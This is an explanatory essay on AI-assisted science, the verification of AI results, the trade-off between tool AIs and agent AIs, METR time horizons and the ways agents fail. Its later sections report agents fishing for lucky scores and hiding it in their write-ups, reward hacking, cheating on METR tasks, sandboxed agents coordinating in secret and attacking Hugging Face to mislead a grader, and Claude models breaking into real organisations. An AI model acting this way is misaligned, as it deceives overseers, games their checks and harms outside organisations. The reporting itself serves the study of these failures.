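RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a product of two large primes. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. In 2020 a team set a record by factoring the 250-digit number on the list, after months of work on tens of thousands of computers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record stood until it was broken twice in 16 days.

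On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number and claimed that it divides RSA-260, which has 260 digits. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that confirming this takes a single division. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the larger RSA-896 with Claude on 19 September. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two factors with almost no other text, and a reader can start checking them by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. A computer can check the remaining digits instantly.

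*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips. The software then computed the factors in ten days, using about 30 chip-years, or roughly 1,100 chips running at once. A mistake in Claude's code could have wasted the ten days, but nobody has to inspect the code to trust the result, because multiplying the two numbers shows whether they give RSA-896.

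Anthropic announced another discovery by agents that month, but what they had found was much less certain. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In early October its function was still unknown, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). The agents could compare sequences quickly, and a computer can confirm that a sequence is in a database, but no quick test shows what an unfamiliar enzyme does in a living cell. Biologists usually have to make the enzyme and run experiments, which take much longer than 21 hours and can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested.

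The number of agents therefore matters less in biology than it did for Navier–Stokes. Ten times as many agents might produce ten times as many candidate enzymes, but the laboratory could still test only a few. Before testing, a designer has to rank the candidates with a learned judge or a rough proxy, so false acceptances become a problem again when the search is large.

### What a passing result leaves open

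Lean verifies the statement it is given, and Quanta Magazine notes that people must still confirm that it is the one mathematicians meant to prove. This is manageable for a famous problem, because many experts know the official wording and can compare it with a fairly short formal version. The length of the proof does not make that comparison harder. A new specification for a bank's software does not have a similar community of experts who can check it against what was intended.

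A written proof can be wrong even when the two statements match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to put the argument into Lean, the model wrote a sound proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

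Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work. One step in the Navier–Stokes paper limits the size of a function's derivatives by using four further derivatives of another function. The closest statement in the Lean version needs five, so it is weaker, and it has a different proof. They argue that Lean has confirmed the main theorem but not the paper's argument, so the paper needs the same review as any other, though they do not claim that it is wrong. The lack of confirmation matters to mathematicians who want to reuse one of the paper's intermediate results.

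They also prove that translating mathematical writing faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do in every case. No automatic translator can therefore be perfect for all possible texts. Experts can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version, though the work may be slow.

Sometimes there is no written argument to compare. Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is huge and exists only in Lean. Tao lists it as the least "digested" of the three November results and expects extracting its strategy to take time. Mathematicians can use the theorem immediately, but they value proofs largely for ideas that work on other problems. They still have to find those ideas in this proof.

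People also decide which questions are worth answering. The two factors of RSA-896 are useless in themselves, and the prize contest ended long ago. Factoring the number was worthwhile because it showed how much computing it now takes to break a key of that size. Keys in current use are more than twice as long, and Ivezic considers them still beyond the reach of ordinary computers. The proofs about Navier–Stokes have no immediate practical use either, since real fluids are made of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast. Fluid dynamicists care about them because they show how strangely a simple law can behave.

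A proof checker also cannot determine who deserves the credit. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, developed the method that both AI-assisted teams built on. It combines an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one with a singularity, but in their version the outside force was not smooth enough for the prize. Quanta Magazine reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had used OpenAI's products in their work, announced their own proof for the Euler equations with an outside force 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

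OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute has made some researchers wonder whether they can safely share unpublished ideas with an AI company's tools. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) considers this question central to AI-assisted science. Biologists have raised it too. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's enzyme discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and that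 Anthropic denied training Claude on users' conversations.

A correct answer also contains little evidence of how anyone reached it. The factors of RSA-260 are the same whether or not AI helped find them. Lu joked that they came from paper and pencil, and Scientific American at first reported that the work had apparently involved no AI. A later item by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits graphics chips and AI agents.

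When agents have access to networks and other people's data, how they reach an answer can matter more than the answer itself. Lean would accept the same proof if the agents had stolen the main idea or broken into a computer to get more processing power. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated its agents throughout. The evidence of how they behaved is in their records, which include 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes work alone. At one minute per message, a person would need more than 20 working years to read them.

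## What is lost when an AI may not act

If OpenAI's agents had needed one person's approval for each of those 2.7 million messages, their 88-hour search would have taken more than 20 years. Delay is one drawback of letting an AI system answer but not act, and Gwern Branwen describes several others in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay uses "tool AI" for any system that only predicts, classifies or advises, so the term covers checking systems, oracles and Google Maps. Some of its arguments are much stronger than others.

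### People want results, not advice

A driver wants to arrive rather than read directions, and an investor wants a profit rather than excellent advice about the next few microseconds. Branwen concludes that customers will choose an agent over a tool unless the agent is considerably worse. Regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of someone hacking a whole fleet of drones may slow the shift to agents without removing the pressure toward it.

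The case for letting an AI act is strongest where the goal is easy to state and a bad result is easy to undo. It is weaker where the user only needs information. Whoever wanted the factors of RSA-896 needed nothing more once the computer printed them. People also often decide what they want only after hearing advice. A patient who learns the likely outcomes of two treatments may choose the one with the lower survival rate and fewer side effects. A bank that wants to stop its double payments may not want an agent to do so by cutting off another bank.

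Advice can also affect the world if enough people follow it. Google Maps doesn't control any cars, but so many drivers follow its routes that it can make traffic worse, because choosing the fastest route for each driver separately can slow everyone down. Branwen takes this as a sign that there is little difference between advising and acting. If so, we lose less than it seems by forbidding a system to act, but the ban also protects people less than it seems to.

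### A human step limits speed

Suppose a person's part of a job takes a share h of the total time, and engineers make everything else s times faster. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

This factor never exceeds 1/h, however large s becomes. Branwen gives the example of a high-speed trading program in which a human supervisor accounts for half of the delay. Such a program can run at most twice as fast as it does now, so competing with rivals that have no supervisor would ruin it.

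| Human share of the time at the start | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | If the rest is 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The human share of the total time also grows as the machines get faster. If review takes 10% of the time at first, it takes 53% once everything else is ten times faster. The reviewer now looks like the main obstacle, despite working as fast as before.

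In some fields the person eventually adds mistakes as well as delay. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly lost because the human made an error, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Players could see when their own judgement had stopped helping because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, but a bank would find this much harder to see.

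The arithmetic is correct for the time one job takes, but it doesn't limit how many jobs get done. If reviewing a repair takes an hour, 100 reviewers can handle 100 repairs an hour, though each repair still waits and the reviewers cost money. The wait is unworkable in high-speed trading and might be serious during a cyberattack, but it hardly matters for a repair that the bank plans to release next week. People can also set a rule once and have a program apply it thousands of times, as when the bank chose to hold every payment with a fraud score above 0.9.

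Human approval is not always the slowest step in a project. Claude's agents discovered an enzyme, but biologists still have to find out in the laboratory what it does. If experiments take 90% of a project's time and human approval takes 5%, removing the approval shortens the project by only 5%.

### An agent can choose only to answer

Branwen also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent that only reports its answers is a tool, so an agent can do anything a tool can. The best possible agent must therefore do at least as well as the best possible tool, and it can do better where actions help.

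If an agent can do everything a tool can do and success is measured the same way for both, the agent's extra options cannot lower the best possible result or raise the worst. The best possible agent is therefore at least as good as the best possible tool, and the worst possible agent is at least as bad as the worst possible tool. Users get whatever system training happened to produce, which is neither the best nor the worst possible one.

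Branwen acknowledges that an agent needs enough data to learn when its actions do not help, and enough time for its experiments to produce benefits. If a system can either report or block a suspicious payment, and blocking is the better choice in one case out of 100, an ideal agent blocks only that payment. An agent that has learned from too few examples might block five, at least four of them wrongly, and do worse than a system that could only report.

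The proof also shows only what an agent could do, so it is little help to someone who needs to know what it will do. If the bank gives a system no way to send money, the bank can know without studying the system's training that it will make no refunds. An agent that can send money might behave the same way, but the bank would need evidence for that.

### Choosing what to learn from

The essay's most substantial argument is that choosing its actions makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful. Suppose a laboratory wants to know at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a glue fails. If it tests random temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000 tests to find the answer to within about a degree. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs only ten, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves less than one. In simple problems like this, the number of random tests grows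 in proportion to the precision required, while the number of well-chosen tests grows only with the logarithm of that precision.

Some skills are almost impossible to learn from data that somebody else collected. A record of random movements by a robot arm would probably contain no successful grip, so a model could not learn to grip from it. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from the level of a professional to well beyond any human by playing against itself.

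Records of expert work also contain few catastrophic mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a model trained on those records has little data on what such mistakes lead to. Branwen warns that such a tool could be dangerous even though it never acts, because it would fail on anything outside routine use. This is a problem for checking systems because a guardrail has to judge the actions that careful people avoid.

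But the essay counts very different things as actions. When a neural network focuses on one part of a picture, or computes for longer on a hard question, it affects only its own calculation. The same is true of a training program that picks the most useful examples from a stored collection. Even AlphaGo's practice games took place inside a computer. A checking system can do all these things and still only report its results.

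A ban on acting matters more for experiments in the outside world. Even there, a system can propose the next test and leave a person to run it, as Karnofsky suggested in 2012. The laboratory would then receive ten requests in a row and learn the same temperature with the same precision, but later. This arrangement does not work for the robot arm, which needs many thousands of attempts, or in a market that moves faster than a person can respond. For many other problems, the ban only makes the work slower.

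### The length of task that agents complete

The essay predates today's language-model agents, whose abilities are now easier to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

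A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

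| Model | When METR published the result | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last row comes from METR's newest measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the one-week figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold each year.

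The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide mainly because METR then had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more. The November set adds much longer tasks.

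The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for models. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

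METR measured these horizons mostly on tasks with clear instructions and a program that marks the result. The people in the comparison started with as little background as a new employee. METR found that agents score substantially lower when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had six models do tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

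Naam (2026) suggests in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is even larger. OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a research task their models can complete inside the companies. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a general index of model ability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But errors from these sources would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold difference.

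When AI systems may not act, users currently lose the most on tasks whose results a program can grade. On such tasks, they may give up as much as a week of an agent's unattended work at a time. These are also the tasks for which a checker is easiest to build and for which people can most easily use an agent's result without trusting the agent.

### Fixed data and reinforcement learning

The growth in horizons is also relevant to a reply to Branwen that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote when GPT-4 was new. Barak accepted that companies would build agents, and did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. He disagreed with Branwen about where a model's intelligence comes from. A developer who trains on fixed data can adjust a model trillions of times, which would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for the result before each adjustment.

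Barak compared the text predictor inside GPT-3.5 to a forklift. Building the predictor took 99.9% of the computing, and a light adapter then turned it into a chatbot. A trading agent built on GPT-4 would combine a similar predictor with a different adapter. On this view, intelligence and agency are largely separate, and the predictor, which is the more intelligent part, is a tool.

Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning, and progress has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that AI time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days. The doubling time fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's latest figure is equivalent to about 110. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics.

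The timing alone does not prove what caused the faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that growth, notes that models also use more computing when they answer, which may be speeding up progress temporarily. ryan_greenblatt adds that the large increases in reinforcement learning up to August 2025 produced no very large jumps. But it is hard to believe that reinforcement learning is still only a light adapter. Its share of computing is also a poor guide to its importance, because a short final stage of training can determine whether a model can use what it learned earlier.

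Barak was right that waiting for results is a serious obstacle, but it has been a small one where a fast checker exists. A test suite can mark a program in seconds, so a model can learn from a huge number of attempts. Models have improved less at work such as finding new research directions, which nobody can mark that quickly. Reinforcement learning still starts from a model trained on fixed data. Without that training, a model would almost never write a working program by chance, and would have as little to learn from as the robot arm.

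Developers can run all of those attempts in a closed test environment and then release a model that only answers questions, so none of this shows that a system in use has to act. But this training rewards the model for what its outputs achieve, which Bengio and colleagues rule out for a disinterested predictor.

### What tools add to the same model

METR's time horizons do not show how much of an agent's success comes from being able to act. METR tests each model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps, and publishes no horizon for the same model without one. The comparison might not make sense for long tasks. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A model that cannot run the system never encounters the second problem unless a person runs it and reports back.

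In their scheduling tests, Gundawar and colleagues compared each of two models with and without outside help. Adding a loop with a checker raised both models' scores on all four tasks. Part of each gain came from the extra attempts, and both models are old, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence about today's agents.

The gains came from reports about faults in the plans, and neither model booked a flight or hotel. Programmers can similarly let a model run its code in a sealed copy of a software system. A rule against acting in the outside world could allow this, so it may preserve much of what tools add. Researchers could measure how much by giving one model the same number of attempts with no tools, with tools in a sealed copy, and with access to the real system.

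### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) tries to estimate how much the difference is worth to a whole economy. The report compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045, which start with the same population, capital and technology. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and researchers entirely, and companies can run as many copies as their computers allow.

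In Agent World, output Y is

Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωN)]^0.65.

Here K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents, which is zero in Tool World. Each agent does the work of ω people, with ω between 1 and 10. If the agents double total labour while K and A stay the same, output rises by about 57%.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys. Hardware spending is between 0.3% and 10% of output, and hardware prices fall by 15% a year until they reach a floor. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can grow faster than the stock of hardware, which represents agents helping to create more agents.

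Technology improves through research, and each further improvement takes more effort than the last. In Tool World, AI raises each researcher's output by between 10% and 90%. A group of 100 researchers can therefore do the work of at most 190, and research effort can grow further only if more people join. In Agent World, the agents are researchers, and each does the work of between 1 and 20 people. If 1,000 agents that each do the work of two people join the group of 100, the group does the work of 2,100 people, and companies can add more agents the next year.

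Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from their ranges:

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean size of the economy in 2045, compared with no AI | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045 its gross domestic product (GDP) is about 3.6 times that of Tool World. This last figure is inconsistent within the report. It is "nearly four times larger" on the introductory page, three times in the summary and conclusion, and 3.6 times in the results.

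Any of these numbers could mislead a reader about a typical run. If two equal-sized economies grew at the median rates of 4.6% and 2.0% for 20 years, one would end up only about 1.7 times as large as the other. The average ratio is much higher because growth explodes in a few runs, and in some of those Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger. If one run in 1,000 ended with a 1,000-fold difference, that run alone would add about 1 to the average ratio.

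Tool World does better in about 2% of runs, by around 0.1 percentage points a year on average. In those runs, the agents are inefficient and there is too little hardware to run many of them. Overall, the best predictor of the gap is how many agents a unit of computing can support. Nobody has measured this number, and Sytsma varies it by a factor of 1,000 and classes it as "highly speculative".

The model's assumptions largely determine the direction of the result. Sytsma calls it unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as limited by the number of people and removes that limit in Agent World. The model also treats AI and human labour as perfect substitutes, although studies of current AI suggest that the two work better together. The result is therefore a calculation of what would follow if agents could replace people, and is not evidence that they can.

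Sytsma's model also leaves out arrangements between the two worlds. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in isolation, while people chose the problems and decided what to do with the proof. These agents would count as agents in the model because they did research that no person did, yet they needed no power to act outside their own computers. An economy that used AI this way might get some of Agent World's extra research while people kept control over how that research was used. The model cannot show how much extra research it would get, partly because it does not include the time people would need to make those decisions.

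Above all, the model assumes that agents are safe, reliable and aligned with human interests, and that the economy adapts to them without disruption. Sytsma acknowledges this and treats the results as an upper limit on the benefits. To put the omitted risks in proportion, Sytsma calculates that Tool World's other advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its slower growth until 2045, depending on attitudes to risk. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times.

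Sytsma considers the threshold until 2045 relatively modest. In this model, agents never fail badly. Suppose instead that they brought some risk of a disaster that would cost 100 years of GDP at the 2025 level. Avoiding a 3% chance of that disaster would be worth three years of GDP, which is more than the top of the first range. Avoiding a 1% chance would be worth one year, which is less than the bottom. The choice between the two worlds can therefore depend on how often agents fail badly.

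## How agents fail

Agents often fail through ordinary mistakes. Each step of a long job starts from the result of the step before, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, the mistakes are independent and nobody repairs any of them. The chance that the whole job succeeds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%.

For a job of 1,000 steps, it is 0.004%.

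The odds improve quickly if the agent notices and repairs some of its mistakes. If it repairs a share d of them, the chance that a step leaves a lasting mistake is 0.01 × (1 − d).

| Share of mistakes repaired (d) | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing 90% of its mistakes helps an agent as much as making 90% fewer. The share it can repair depends on the task as well as the agent. When a coding agent breaks a program, a test may expose the fault within seconds, and the agent can restore the old version. An agent that sends money to the wrong customer may not find out for weeks, and by then the customer may have spent the money.

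Checking for mistakes can also do harm, because the agent may "correct" something that was right. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes but spoils 2% of its good steps, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 12%, lower than if it never checked. The 2% rate is realistic, because the models Stav and colleagues tested sometimes spoiled right answers at least that often.

Agents can nevertheless complete much longer tasks than they used to. METR's time horizons rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, this increase would mean that lasting mistakes had become about 1,400 times rarer. On the same assumption, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

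However, the assumption that an agent's failures are independent is crude. GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks near its horizon and always failed on others, which would be unlikely if its failures were independent. Some tasks probably contain a step that the agent cannot do at all, in which case checking the other steps more carefully would not help.

### Consistency on easy questions

A model that usually gets a question right may still get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get every variant in a family right on all four tries, the same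 five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would answer all 16 questions in a family correctly only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the mistakes cluster in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text questions.

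Kelly and colleagues left out any question that five earlier models all got right every time, so their error rates don't represent everyday use. They also tested single answers, not agents. But a browser agent has to work out what is on the screen before almost every click, so poor vision could cause more problems for it than for a chatbot.

Agents also vary from run to run. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* ran its tests three times with different random choices, and only 79% of cases in the 2026 benchmark got the same verdict all three times. The average scores hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between any two runs. A published score can therefore be a precise average but a poor guide to whether an agent will finish a particular job.

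### Agents as researchers

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two agents the open-ended task of inventing a better way to train models. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Owen and Bye compared the results with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

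On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that broke the rules. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Fable 5 is 2%.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would sometimes produce a higher score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both agents described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Anyone who wanted to use the results would have had to check all of them.

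Newer models that apparently knew the SDPO paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra based its method on a partial version of SDPO without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. Even agents that had the right idea had trouble carrying it out.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two further case studies, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the main questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

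When an agent makes a serious engineering mistake, it often finds out quickly because the program crashes. But code that tests a poor research idea can run perfectly and produce a neat table of results, so the agent has to notice the problem by its own judgement. It therefore probably repairs a smaller share of its research mistakes than of its engineering mistakes.

### Choosing the highest score

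The reruns in Epoch AI's test are a simple case of choosing by a score that depends partly on luck. Let v be the true value of a candidate, such as a new training method, and let e be the error in measuring it. The score is

u = v + e.

Suppose a candidate's true value v and measurement error e are independent and follow the same normal distribution, centred on zero. A candidate that scores u = v + e is then worth u/2 on average, because v and e contribute equally to the score. With a more precise measurement, less of the score is luck. If the error is half as widely spread as the true values, a candidate is worth 80% of its score on average.

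When all candidates have the same true value, a high score is due only to luck. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will score about 1.9 points above the method's average. Running the method again would probably reveal this, because the new score is unlikely to be as high.

This kind of luck makes results disappointing, but searching still isn't harmful. The first three columns of the table below show what happens when an agent tries more candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. Values are in standard deviations of v, and an average candidate has a value of zero.

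| Candidates tried | Highest score | True value of the winner | True value if one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

As the agent tries more candidates, the winner's score overstates its value by a growing amount, but that value keeps rising. In the last column, one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault that gives it the top score regardless of its value. An agent that tries ten candidates will almost never trigger the fault, but one that tries 10,000 almost certainly will, and the candidate it keeps will be no better than average. A measure can therefore work well when an agent tries few candidates and fail completely when it tries many.

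### Changing the measurement

An agent can sometimes raise its score without looking for a better candidate at all. If it can interfere with the measurement, the score becomes

u = v + e + m,

where m is whatever the agent adds. The score can then be as high as the instrument allows while v stays the same or falls.

For example, the bank might judge its agent by a weekly count of double payments. The agent could bring the count to zero by repairing the payment program, or by changing the report so that two equal payments count as one. Repeating the measurement can expose a lucky score, but it won't expose this change, because next week's count will come from the same altered report.

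OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two similar cases from training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test set-up, copied the hidden original into its answer and received a reward. Another agent had to make a post on a practice website show a certain time, although the site had no way to set one. It took control of the underlying system, changed the time there and also received a reward.

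Gaming also makes it hard to measure what agents can do. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on enough tasks that its time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted them:

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
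| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The usual rule is reasonable for someone who wants to know how often the agent will do the job properly. But an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve exploiting security flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment. Without instructions from any person, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

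The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the grader would also check how they got each flag.

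The agents looked for ways to mislead the grader. According to Wijk and colleagues, this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the grader worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the later stages better, because by then most of the agents already had the right flag, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports.

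The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting what they already had, and the attack did not raise their scores.

Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have no solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join in.

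Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was wrong or outside their task, but joined anyway. They expected the research on cheating to be useful to all of them and tended to help their "peers". Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances.

The finding on motive has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic had to revise its account of a similar set of cases for this reason.

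### Four break-ins by Claude

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. It reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, but only 9.2 million of those records showed signs of internet access. The overall rate of roughly one case per 100 million records therefore doesn't show how often a model would do this if it had the opportunity.

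All four cases happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Four models were involved:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
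- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it recognised its mistake, although in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

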